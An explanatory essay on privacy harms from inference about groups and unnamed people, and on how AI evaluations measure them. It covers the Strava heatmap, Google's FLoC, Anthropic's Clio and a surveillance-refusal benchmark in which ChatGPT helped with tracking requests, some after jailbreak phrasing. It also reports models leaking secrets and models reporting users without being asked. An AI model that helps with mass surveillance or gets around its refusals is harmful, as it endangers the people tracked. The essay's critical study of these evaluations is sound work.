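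In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, the law professor Viljoen (2021) argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, so that they can apply what they learn to anyone with the same features. She distinguishes two kinds of relationship, which the review site Jotwell illustrates with a person who uploads a photo of a new dog to Instagram. That person has a *vertical* relationship with the company, which the terms of service govern, and *horizontal* relationships with others who share the same traits, which no contract covers.

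In the LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen argues from her own case that if she lets Google collect her data, even for a wage, Google can use it to profile other women, other millennials, other cat lovers and other people who let their phone batteries die. Giving her better consent forms or more money would not help those people. Viljoen concludes that the wrong lies in data uses that create or deepen inequality, and that democratic institutions should decide which uses to allow.

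Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), in *Group Privacy*, ask whether a group can have privacy of its own, beyond the privacy of its members. They argue that software creates groups by choosing which features matter. For example, a search of bus passengers for children who need an adult with them creates one group, and a search for pensioners who qualify for a discount creates another. Members may never learn that their group exists, which the book argues doesn't weaken the group's claim to privacy but does make it hard to use. A tribe or a trade union can appoint someone to speak for it, but a group such as people who let their phone batteries die cannot. According to the book, the European Court of Human Rights doesn't accept complaints from groups in any case.

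In *Predictive privacy*, the philosopher Mühlhoff (2023) treats the privacy claim as belonging to the individual. He defines a violation of someone's predictive privacy as predicting personal information about them, correctly or not, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. For example, an insurer that acts on a study showing that smokers get cancer more often is betting that one particular smoker will. Mühlhoff calls this step from the group to the person the "prediction gap" and argues that ordinary statistics doesn't justify it.

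That last argument is weaker than the rest. An insurer doesn't need to know which smokers will fall ill, only what 10,000 of them will cost, so a price based on the group's rate involves no mistake in reasoning. The difference between a group's rate and what is true of one member matters much more for a decision that is right or wrong about one person, such as a police stop. Mühlhoff's definition is very broad, because almost any prediction could lead to unequal treatment. Read literally, it would cover a hospital that uses patient records to predict which people most need a free check-up without telling them.

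### Is the disagreement about harm?

Both sides accept that Mary loses money. Dwork wrote in 2011 that the finding harms Mary. In 2013, she and the law scholar Deirdre Mulligan argued in *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair* that more privacy controls would not fix the sorting of people by their data, because much of the problem is unfairness. So far, the two sides are describing the same harm under different names.

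The name does affect which laws apply. If Mary's premium is a privacy problem, she might expect data protection regulators to handle it, but their powers mostly depend on somebody holding data about her. If it is a fairness problem, other laws already restrict the use of accurate statistics. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different prices. Insurers had evidence that the sexes differ in life expectancy and car accidents, but the Court decided the case on equal treatment. In the United States, health insurers generally can't charge people more for being ill, though federal law allows them to charge smokers up to 50% more.

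In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff calls differential privacy and predictive privacy "antagonists". He argues that a promise of strong anonymity persuades people to hand over sensitive data, which companies then use to train models that classify everyone else. He also suspects that industry promotes differential privacy for this reason, but gives no evidence about companies' motives. Still, users could plausibly misunderstand the promise, as he fears. A company that trains its advertising model with differential privacy can truthfully say that it protects its users' data, and a user could easily take that to mean that the model won't predict her income.

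Scholars also disagree about what to restrict. Mühlhoff wants the law to limit building predictive models, even from anonymous data, which the GDPR leaves almost unregulated. Bun and colleagues see learning from populations as the purpose of statistics. Restricting how models are used seems the better general rule, since the same model can often both help and harm people. But some models have hardly any good use, such as one that predicts sexual orientation from Facebook Likes. Once such a model exists, a company can apply it to millions of people at almost no cost, and anyone can copy it, so a rule that applies only after misuse would come late.

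### Joggers around military bases

Strava makes an app that records runs and bicycle rides. In November 2017 it published an updated world map that combined about a billion of its users' activities, with brighter lines where more people had exercised. The map had no names, and Strava had left out activities that users marked as private.

In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that Strava's map showed military bases. In parts of Syria, Afghanistan and the Sahel, hardly any local people used Strava, so the bright loops in otherwise dark areas mostly came from foreign soldiers running around their camps. In cities, soldiers' runs were hidden among everyone else's. Satellite pictures already showed many of these bases, but the map also showed which ones were in use and which routes people took inside and around them.

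The risk fell on everyone at a base, including people who had never installed the app. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to the map, so this is a case of risk rather than known injury. The Pentagon still took the risk seriously enough to ban staff in operational areas from using location features on their devices in August 2018.

Differential privacy would probably not have hidden the military bases on Strava's map. Dwork and Roth show that a guarantee of ε for one person weakens to kε for a group of *k* people. They call this "group privacy", but it has little to do with the idea that Taylor and colleagues discuss. With an ε of 0.1, one jogger can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. Fifty joggers together can change it by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148, so a map could hide each soldier's runs well and still show the camp. A less accurate map could hide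 the camp too, but it would also lose the running paths in small towns, which Strava's users wanted to see.

In March 2018, Strava changed its heatmap to hide little-used routes until several people had recorded activities there, and it limited the street-level view to registered users. The minimum number of users protects someone who runs alone from home, but it doesn't hide a military base where fifty people jog.

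### Google's advertising cohorts

Google designed Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), a system based on groups, to replace the cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites. The Chrome browser would look at the sites someone had visited in the past week and place them in a cohort of people with similar browsing. Websites would see only the cohort's number, and each cohort would contain at least 2,000 people, much as k-anonymity sets a minimum group size.

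A cohort number has no meaning until someone studies the cohort's behaviour. If a pharmacy notices that visitors to its website from cohort 1,354 often buy a treatment for depression, it can show an advert for that treatment to the next visitor from the cohort, who may never have looked for it. Google anticipated this and tested for *sensitive cohorts* before the trial. For each cohort, it measured the share of members who had visited sites in categories its advertising rules already treated as sensitive, such as medicine and religion. If that share was more than ten percentage points above the share among all users, Chrome would not reveal the cohort. This rule blocked about 2% of roughly 34,000 cohorts.

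A limit in percentage points works well for common interests but badly for rare ones. If 2% of all users visit sites about a certain disease, a cohort in which 11% do so would pass, even though its members are more than five times as likely as others to have visited such a site. The test also covered only visits to sensitive sites. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that ordinary browsing can correlate with race or religion. To check for that, Google would have needed data on its users' race and religion, which most people would not want it to collect.

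Google began testing FLoC in March 2021 on a small share of Chrome users in several countries, without asking them first. It ended the trial that summer and dropped FLoC in January 2022. Later that year, Alex Berke and Dan Calacci of MIT rebuilt the system and ran it on a year of browsing data from more than 90,000 American devices. They did not find a significant risk that cohorts would reveal people's race or income, which critics had feared. The more serious problem was that cohorts could be used to single out individual devices. People's cohorts changed from week to week, and the sequence was unique for more than half of the devices after three weeks and for more than 95% after four. The minimum of 2,000 people per cohort therefore gave very little protection against a website that recorded each visitor's cohorts over time.

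### Summaries of chatbot conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model notes the main features of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software then groups conversations with similar topics, and another model reads a sample from each group and writes a short title and description. Analysts see the descriptions on a map, where they can move from a broad category such as writing to a narrow one such as help with a dark comedy.

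Clio is cheap, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, and seems accurate. It put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations with known topics into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It found that care for the elderly comes up more often in Japanese conversations than it usually does in other languages. It also uncovered a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines, which Anthropic banned.

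Clio has four safeguards:

- The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
- Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
- The model that describes each group has the same instructions about private details.
- A final model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. This definition is broader than those in most privacy rules and would cover a small military camp. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the final descriptions contained private information. But the safeguards have no mathematical guarantee because, according to the paper, such guarantees are difficult to apply to free text.

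This leaves room for a determined attacker. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of the invented conversations they targeted in a copy of Clio running on their own machines. They told Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and said it was working on better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 Anthropic opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers. It reported that auditors were "unable to reidentify any users". Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker among the outside researchers or their acquaintances. Annamalai's team didn't attack the live service, so nobody has shown that a real user's details leaked this way. They think only a formal guarantee would settle the matter, and at least one similar system, URANIA, already has one.

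A formal guarantee would still protect only the people whose conversations Clio analyzes. Suppose Clio accurately reported that speakers of one language ask Claude about forged documents unusually often. An immigration officer who read this might look harder at every applicant who speaks the language, including those who have never used a chatbot. Clio's rule about small groups doesn't prevent this, since millions of people may speak the language and Anthropic built the tool to describe large groups. None of the four safeguards checks whether a true, anonymous description would lead people to treat a group worse. A company could add such a check, but it would have to decide which true findings to withhold, and the same finding about care for the elderly can help a government plan and also embarrass it.

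### Same method, different uses

In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men who were in hospital for other reasons. Only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The finding has since saved a very large number of people who were not in the study, which was possible only because it applied to them too. A rule that stopped statistics from affecting people outside the data would have prevented the rise in Mary's premium, but it would also have prevented those lives from being saved.

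Whether a finding helps or harms people therefore depends on how it is used. Taylor and colleagues, borrowing from the sociologist David Lyon, separate monitoring for care, such as epidemiology, from monitoring for control, such as policing. That is a reasonable starting point, but one system can do both. American regulators have used the surname method to check whether lenders charge Black and Hispanic borrowers more for car loans, because lenders are generally not allowed to record a borrower's race. A landlord could use the same guesses about race to discriminate.

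In an opinion article for IAPP, the privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey gives the example of Alice, who agrees to share health data from a wearable device. The data help a model find a raised cancer risk in her ZIP code. Her neighbour Bob never used the device, but the model now marks him as a higher risk too. A health service could use this inference to offer Bob a scan, and an insurer could use the same inference to charge him more.

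Several differences between these uses seem to matter more than whether anyone calls them private. Bob gains from the scan, while only the insurer and its customers elsewhere gain from the higher price. He can turn down the scan, but he may not know why his insurance costs more. A mistake about the scan means an unnecessary appointment, while a mistake about his insurance means he loses money every year. He also can't do much about his ZIP code, whereas Mary can at least try to stop smoking, which is the usual defence of charging smokers more. That defence is weaker for people who became addicted at fifteen.

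Barocas and Nissenbaum suggest learning from medicine, where an ethics board must judge a study worthwhile before anyone asks patients for consent. Companies that build predictive models rarely face a similar review. But ethics boards mainly protect participants. Under American research rules, they are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks.

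From 1990, many members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to Arizona State University, most of them believing it was for diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors. The findings described the whole tribe, including people who had never given blood, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of where it came from. The university settled with 41 members in 2010 for $700,000.

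## What do AI evaluations of privacy count today?

The closest thing to an ethics review for a commercial AI model is an *evaluation*, a test that the developer or an outside group runs, usually before release. A scoring rule marks the model's response to each test item as a pass or a failure, and the published result is normally the share that passed or failed. A model can score very well and still help with something harmful that the scoring rule doesn't cover.

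Two requests make useful test cases. In one, an officer gives an AI agent the logs of a city's street cameras, which describe clothing but contain no names, and asks where the passenger in the green parka went during March. In the other, a shopping centre asks the agent to use visitors' movements to score how likely each of them is to steal. The agent can fulfil both requests without knowing or revealing who anybody is.

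### Leaked training records

*PrivacyFlow* (2026), a paper on privacy in AI agents, describes memorisation as the traditional focus of privacy research on language models. A model has memorised a text from its training data if it can reproduce that text, which may include someone's phone number or address.

In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a way to test for this with an invented secret. They add a sentence such as "the random number is", followed by nine random digits, to the training text. After training, they estimate where the true digits rank among all billion possible endings, ordered by the probability the model gives each one. The score is

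exposure = log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(rank)

If the true number ranks first, exposure is about 30 bits, and the model has memorised the number. If it ranks in the middle, exposure is 1 bit, about what chance would produce.

Other tests try to extract real records from a trained model. In 2021 Carlini's group generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, checked the 1,800 passages that seemed most likely to be memorised, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Of these, 46 contained people's names and 32 contained contact details. In 2023 several of the same researchers spent about $200 on ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, mostly by asking it to repeat one word forever.

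Memorisation tests would miss both test cases. The officer supplies the camera logs, so the agent doesn't need to reproduce anything from its training data, and a model that passed every memorisation test could trace the parka as well as any other.

### Replies that reveal private details

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, scores a model's replies to hazardous prompts. MLCommons lists twelve hazard categories, including privacy, and more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them kept private for official tests. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, specialised evaluator models decide whether each reply is "violating" or "non-violating". A system's grade depends on how its share of violating replies compares with that of reference models. When MLCommons published the first results in December 2024, no system earned the top grade, which requires that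 fewer than 0.1% of replies be violating.

The privacy category mainly covers sensitive, non-public information that could endanger a particular person. A typical item might ask for a named neighbour's medical history, and a reply that supplied it would fail. An evaluator might also fail a reply that helped someone follow one stranger in a green parka, since the stranger is a particular person even without a name. The shopping centre's request fits the category poorly because the visitors' movements were visible to everyone there and the agent's output is a column of scores that contains no secrets.

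### Information in the wrong place

Many newer tests draw on *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may reasonably share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see. Whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, its type and the terms on which it was shared.

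ConfAIde, published in 2023 by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, turned this into test items. In one type of item, colleagues in a meeting discuss a secret, such as a surprise party, before the person it concerns joins the call. The model must then summarise the meeting for that person, and it fails if the summary includes the secret. Across the harder items, GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of situations where people would have kept it to themselves, and ChatGPT did so in 57%.

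*PrivacyLens* (2024) tested agents that act for a user, for instance by reading the user's messages and then writing an email. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases, and Meta's Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even with instructions to protect privacy. *CI-Work* (2026) applied the idea to office tasks, each of which gave an agent four facts that the recipient needed and four that the agent should withhold. Violation rates ranged from 16% for DeepSeek-R1 to 51% for Grok-3. Models that passed on more of the necessary facts also tended to leak more of the sensitive ones, so a low leakage rate may partly mean that a model is unhelpful.

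A few of these tests come close to measuring aggregation. CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, gives a model a long profile of an invented user and then many separate tasks, such as writing to a landlord or an employer. Over one task, GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the details it should have withheld. Over forty tasks it revealed 9.6%, and an evaluation that tested each task separately would have missed most of that increase.

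In theory, contextual integrity covers nameless data very well. People on a station platform accept that strangers will glance at them, but not that somebody will compile a month of their journeys, and the norm doesn't depend on a name. The benchmarks cover much less, because their scoring rules check for particular secrets that the designers placed in the input. Both test cases would pass, because the parka's path is not in the input and the officer who asked for it is the intended recipient. No single camera recorded the path, and the agent creates it by joining the sightings.

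### Requests refused

Another kind of test sends a model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. Because these tests count requests, they can cover ones about unnamed people if the designers consider such requests harmful and include some.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests published on 1 September, describes two formats for testing surveillance. In the simpler one, the company sends single harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reports the share of replies that did not help with the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.7% without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and 99.5% with the one used on Anthropic's own website. Anthropic counts cautious replies as failures if they include too much procedural detail.

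Anthropic tests tracking and surveillance with a separate set of longer conversations. Its policy experts describe a user, including their aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user, often getting to the harmful purpose only gradually. The tested model succeeds only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation, judged by a rubric for that risk area. Without a system prompt, the new model did worse on tracking and surveillance than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5. The website's system prompt improved results across the areas tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that this model also did worse on surveillance than Claude Opus 5.

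The comparison over time needs some care because Anthropic had updated the surveillance conversations by June to keep up with new tactics. The company also switched off its extra production safeguards, so the results describe the models more than the products. It has since released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

It is unclear whether the officer's request would count as a failure, because Anthropic explains how it builds the conversations but does not spell out the surveillance rubric. Its usage policy forbids tracking a person's location without their consent, whether or not the person is named, so a test that follows the policy would probably count the parka case. An officer who gives a plausible reason at the start and never reveals a worse one is harder to judge. The card's new set of conversations about influence operations may handle scores better. It includes requests to profile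 dissidents and activists, some of which look like ordinary work such as classifying posts, and it treats partial help as harmful.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, from August 2024, includes a test that would catch some guesses about an unnamed person. OpenAI gave the model voice recordings and asked it to infer things like the speaker's intelligence, religion or criminal history, which nobody can determine from a voice. The model passed if it declined or hedged its answer. The score rose from 60% for an early version to 84% for the released one. The test covers only guesses from voices, so it would not include a request to score shoppers by their movements. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, included a personal data category in its tests of disallowed content. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, gave even less detail about particular harms. It reported how the overall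 rate of policy violations had changed since the previous model, but a reader cannot tell from that how the model handles surveillance.

### Testing for surveillance itself

Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, reports that well-known benchmarks of harmful requests, such as HarmBench and AgentHarm, have no dedicated surveillance category. SocialHarmBench, which has 585 prompts across seven categories, does include one for surveillance. But its designers left out requests that could plausibly be innocent, so that every prompt would be clearly harmful. That makes scoring easier, but it removes the requests that matter most for tracking people without identifying them, because those requests often look like routine engineering.

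Hussain kept such requests, putting 110 prompts to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026, with the final set run in May. Half were plain requests and half used *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get past a model's refusals. People read every reply and counted it as "answered" if it gave substantive help with the surveillance task.

| Category | Example of a request | Answered |
|---|---|---|
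| Combined systems | Design a social credit scheme | 11 of 12 |
| Infrastructure | Plan licence plate readers across a metropolitan area | 12 of 15 |
| Targeting individuals | Predict from public posts who will join a protest | 12 of 17 |
| Guessing private traits | Infer immigration status from social media | 11 of 16 |
| Writing code | Log every new face that a webcam records | 11 of 17 |
| Automated planning | Run a workflow that monitors activists | 8 of 15 |
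| Disinformation and censorship | Write fabricated news articles | 8 of 18 |

ChatGPT answered 33 of the 55 plain requests. When Hussain added a jailbreak phrase to the start of the other 22, it answered 8 more. It also answered 40 of the 55 prompts written as jailbreaks, and 35 of those 40 replies neither mentioned a law or ethical concern nor suggested a less intrusive alternative.

Several of the requests had no named target. One asked where to put sensors in street furniture to monitor pedestrians. The reply about plate readers explained how software could combine detections from thousands of cameras to produce "timelines, heat maps, route reconstructions, frequency-of-visit reports". That is the officer's task on the scale of a city, and it counts as a failure because Hussain scores the help a reply gives, whether or not it names anyone.

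Hussain says the success rates describe this set of prompts, so the 60% rate for plain requests should not be read as ChatGPT's general rate of compliance. The prompts were refined partly by trying them on ChatGPT, and each was run only once in a fresh session, apart from the retries. OpenAI's public interface doesn't show which model version produced the answers, so a later researcher could not repeat the test exactly. Deciding what should count as a failure is a bigger problem. A city engineer might have good reasons to ask where to place traffic cameras, and a model that refused everyone would pass the surveillance test but be useless to the engineer. For this reason, Anthropic reports refusals of harmless requests alongside its harm scores.

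The tests also give every request equal weight, so helping to find one person's address counts as one failure, the same as helping with a network that tracks four million drivers.

A different kind of benchmark, *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026), measures how often models report people whose messages they are processing for some other purpose. The rates varied widely between models, and Google's Gemini models reported people most often.

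### What companies must measure

Failing a refusal test doesn't usually stop a release. Each of the main American developers has a separate framework for the risks it considers most serious, with thresholds that can trigger stronger safeguards or a delay. Anthropic's reported results under its Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that speed up AI research, and models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) names thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. Surveillance is instead among the ordinary refusal tests in the September cards.

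The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither has a threshold for mass surveillance or loss of privacy.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies with the most capable models must assess four specified risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole and to fundamental rights, which in the EU include privacy and data protection. The Code leaves each company to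 decide whether its model creates a systemic risk of mass surveillance, and a company that decides it does must analyse that risk.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving surveillance off the list, because the Code covers risks from the most advanced models, and police forces already track cars and people with much simpler software. Flock's cameras would still be there if every frontier model refused to help. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) gives the other side. Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of the Snowden documents, recalls that the National Security Agency collected far more than it could analyse. He argues that existing language models could already join scattered records and interpret them in real time, so whether governments do this depends only on policy and budgets. His scenario of federal agents using such a system to break up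 protests is imaginary, but he is right that reading and combining records used to be the bottleneck, and language models do that work well. On that view, surveillance belongs among the risks that developers have to measure.

Listing a risk in the Code seems to make it easier to dispute a company's judgment about that risk. Anthropic tests its models for harmful manipulation, which is on the Code's list, against a defined threshold. In September it reported that a version of Fable 5.1 without safety training had scored within the range for that threshold, though it called the result inconclusive. Readers can dispute that judgment because Anthropic had to state it, but nobody has to make a similar judgment about surveillance.

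### The dispute with the Pentagon

Policymakers and companies have nevertheless fought publicly over AI and mass surveillance. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), Anthropic was willing to let the US Department of Defense use Claude in war, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The department demanded "every lawful use", and a $200 million contract collapsed.

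The Pentagon's spokesman said in February 2026 that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a statement that month that the law had not caught up with AI. He wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble those scattered and individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei was making the aggregation argument about his own company's product. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency already held that buying location data needs no warrant, so the two sides could both reject "mass surveillance" and still disagree about whether the term, and therefore Anthropic's condition, covered such purchases.

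The Pentagon had a reasonable point too. An elected government normally decides how its armed forces use lawful tools, and it is hard to work with a supplier that can veto particular operations. The department could have bought from another company. Instead it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, and Anthropic sued. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she found the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism and was not based on a credible threat. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her description in its title.

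*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the ruling blocks the label and the orders for agencies and contractors to cut ties, but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The ruling did not define mass surveillance or decide whether Claude may be used for it.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic failed, and after criticism it announced added wording on surveillance. The wording rules out deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired "personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon's lawyers could argue either way about whether that description covers phone locations listed under advertising identifiers, much as European lawyers do about the GDPR.

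## How should AI evaluations count harm when nobody is identified?

If an evaluator counts only the people whose names a system reveals, a system that reveals no names gets a perfect score, whatever else it does. The result depends heavily on what the evaluator chooses to count.

Suppose a shopping centre has 100,000 visitors a day, and its cameras feed AI software that stores no names. The software links the pictures of 90% of visitors into paths. It also flags people it classifies as likely shoplifters. Of all visitors, 5% have stolen from a shop in the past year. The software flags 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. These rates also apply to visitors without a path, because the software can flag someone from a single picture.

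Of 100,000 visitors a day, 5,000 are shoplifters. The software flags 3,500 of them and 9,500 of the other 95,000 visitors, so 73% of its 13,000 daily flags are wrong.

In this invented case, guards question one in a hundred flagged visitors, or 130 people a day, of whom 95 are innocent. Teenagers make up a fifth of visitors, and the software wrongly flags 20% of innocent teenagers but only 7.5% of other innocent visitors. Reconstructing one visitor's path from the recordings took a guard two hours before the centre bought the software and now takes a minute.

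### Six units

| Unit | Result for one day | What it captures | What it misses | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People named | 0 | Exposure to employers, relatives and others who know the person | Everything this centre does | Deleting names and changing nothing else |
| People singled out | 90,000 | The power to find someone again | What anybody does with that power | Refusing to link pictures, even to find a lost child |
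| Sensitive facts inferred | 3,500 | Discovery of things people kept to themselves | The 9,500 wrong flags | Bad guesses |
| People treated worse | 130 | Injuries that a court might recognise | People who stay away because they feel watched | Acting on flags in ways nobody notices |
| Groups disadvantaged | 1 (teenagers) | Patterns that no single visitor can see | Harm spread evenly over everyone | Treating all groups equally badly |
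| Fall in the cost of watching | 120-fold | New powers before anyone abuses them | Who gets hurt, and how badly | Slow or expensive software |

Counting sensitive facts can make a less accurate system look less harmful. If the software flagged 13,000 visitors at random, it would catch only about 650 shoplifters. The count of sensitive facts would fall from 3,500 to 650, even though the number of innocent people flagged would rise to 12,350. An evaluator can avoid this by counting every inference, true or false, which gives 13,000 for both versions. That still doesn't distinguish the useful version from the random one, so the evaluator also needs to count wrong flags separately.

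The group measure has a similar flaw. The centre could remove the gap between teenagers and everyone else by wrongly flagging 20% of all innocent visitors. Nobody would then belong to a disadvantaged group, but the number of wrong flags would double to 19,000.

A second invented centre next door compares every face at the entrance with photographs of 50 people it has banned. On a typical day it names 25 visitors, five of them wrongly, and deletes all the other faces within seconds. Counting people named makes it the worse centre, by 25 to 0, even though it singles out 25 people instead of 90,000 and stops 25 instead of 130. Some visitors would still prefer the first centre, because the second scans everyone's face, but it is hard to defend a test that ranks the first centre higher because it doesn't identify the people it follows.

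Most published measures of AI ethics don't assess effects on people. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers. Of the 112 privacy measures, 63% assessed the data that go into a system. Typical examples were the minimum group size in a k-anonymous table and an attacker's success rate at guessing a sensitive label. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm to a user. They also found no measures of political or civic harm, such as people avoiding a protest because of cameras.

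### Harm compared with what?

Some of the 9,500 wrong flags might have happened without the software. To measure the harm an AI system adds, an evaluator compares it with a *baseline*, which is what could already be done without the system. Suppose the guards, working from their own suspicions, used to pick out 200 innocent visitors a day. The previous version of the software wrongly flagged 9,300, and a competitor's product would wrongly flag 10,000. The new version then adds 9,300 wrong flags compared with the guards and 200 compared with the previous version, but produces 500 fewer than the competitor's product.

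Evaluations could plausibly measure harm against several baselines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes fixed historical standards from assessments of *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, lists human performance, the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model among the options. It considers marginal risk a generally sensible approach, partly because it is easier to measure than total risk.

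*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline moves with the technology. It warns that when the baseline does move, each new model can look safe next to the last one while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. In the shopping centre, ten updates that each added 200 wrong flags a day would together add 2,000, though no single update would look alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with existing models a "slippery slope" for companies that publish their models' weights. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that companies should state increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The centre's supplier could truthfully describe 200 more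 wrong flags a day as a 2% increase.

Some companies go further and compare themselves with rivals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's framework lets it justify releasing a model partly by how little risk the model adds to what competitors already offer. The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if users can get the same help elsewhere. That may be true of dangerous instructions, which do their damage once somebody has them, but it works badly for camera software. If a second shopping centre installs the software, its visitors face wrong flags they didn't face before, however many the first centre produces. GovAI makes the related point that accidents tend to rise with the number of users.

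The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk, one of its main categories, against a moving baseline. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a risk counts as systemic under the Act only if the most advanced models increase it significantly, so even a high risk doesn't count if it is roughly the same in weaker models. Camera tracking could easily be such a risk.

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan describe the same drift in privacy law. They define "privacy nicks" as uses of technology that expose people a little more but pose little immediate risk. Judges and lawmakers often ask how much privacy people reasonably expect, and people get used to each nick, so they expect less privacy when the next one comes. For example, a town accepts street cameras on condition that police don't use facial recognition. Years later the upgrade costs almost nothing, and opponents struggle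 to argue against it because the town has already paid for the cameras. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan concede that nobody knows how widely or deeply routine surveillance makes people approve of it, but their argument about falling costs doesn't depend on that effect.

There is therefore a strong case for a fixed baseline, but somebody has to measure it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risk without AI from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. This works for recorded crimes, but hardly anyone recorded how many strangers a guard used to watch in a day, or how many of them were innocent. A controlled comparison could fill the gap now, but it will become more artificial as fewer investigators remember how to work without AI. It makes sense to measure work done without AI soon, keep that figure as the baseline, and publish each new version's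 change from it alongside the change from the previous version.

### The model or the place where it runs?

Two centres could run the same software with very different results, and no test of the software alone could reveal the difference. One might delete every path at closing time and use flags only to decide where to put staff, while the other keeps paths for five years and sends a guard after each flag.

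In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed three layers of evaluation, summarised in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). Capability tests examine the AI system alone. Human interaction tests examine what happens when particular people use it for particular purposes. Systemic tests look for effects on institutions and society, including some that appear only at scale. *CENTRY* (2026) reaches a similar position from risk management. It defines AI risk as the expected size of the harm from a system's behaviour, which depends on data, algorithms, computing resources and where the system runs. It therefore proposes estimating risk continually after release.

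Developers have a fair reason to test mostly at the first layer, since a company that sells a general model cannot see what every customer does with it. For the same reason, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) left effects on people and society out of its review of what developers report. It scored 186 release reports from 0 to 3 for detail. On privacy, defined mainly as memorisation and leakage, Google averaged 1.27, OpenAI 0.47 and Anthropic 0.11. The scores measure how much the companies disclosed, not how safe their models were, but they suggest that outsiders learned little even about the layer developers can test.

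Safety standards may also lead developers to overlook this kind of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give priority to an international guide that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and they describe life and physical integrity as the main things to protect. A wrong flag seldom threatens either. They also observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so a developer may never consider who else could use them to follow visitors around a shopping centre.

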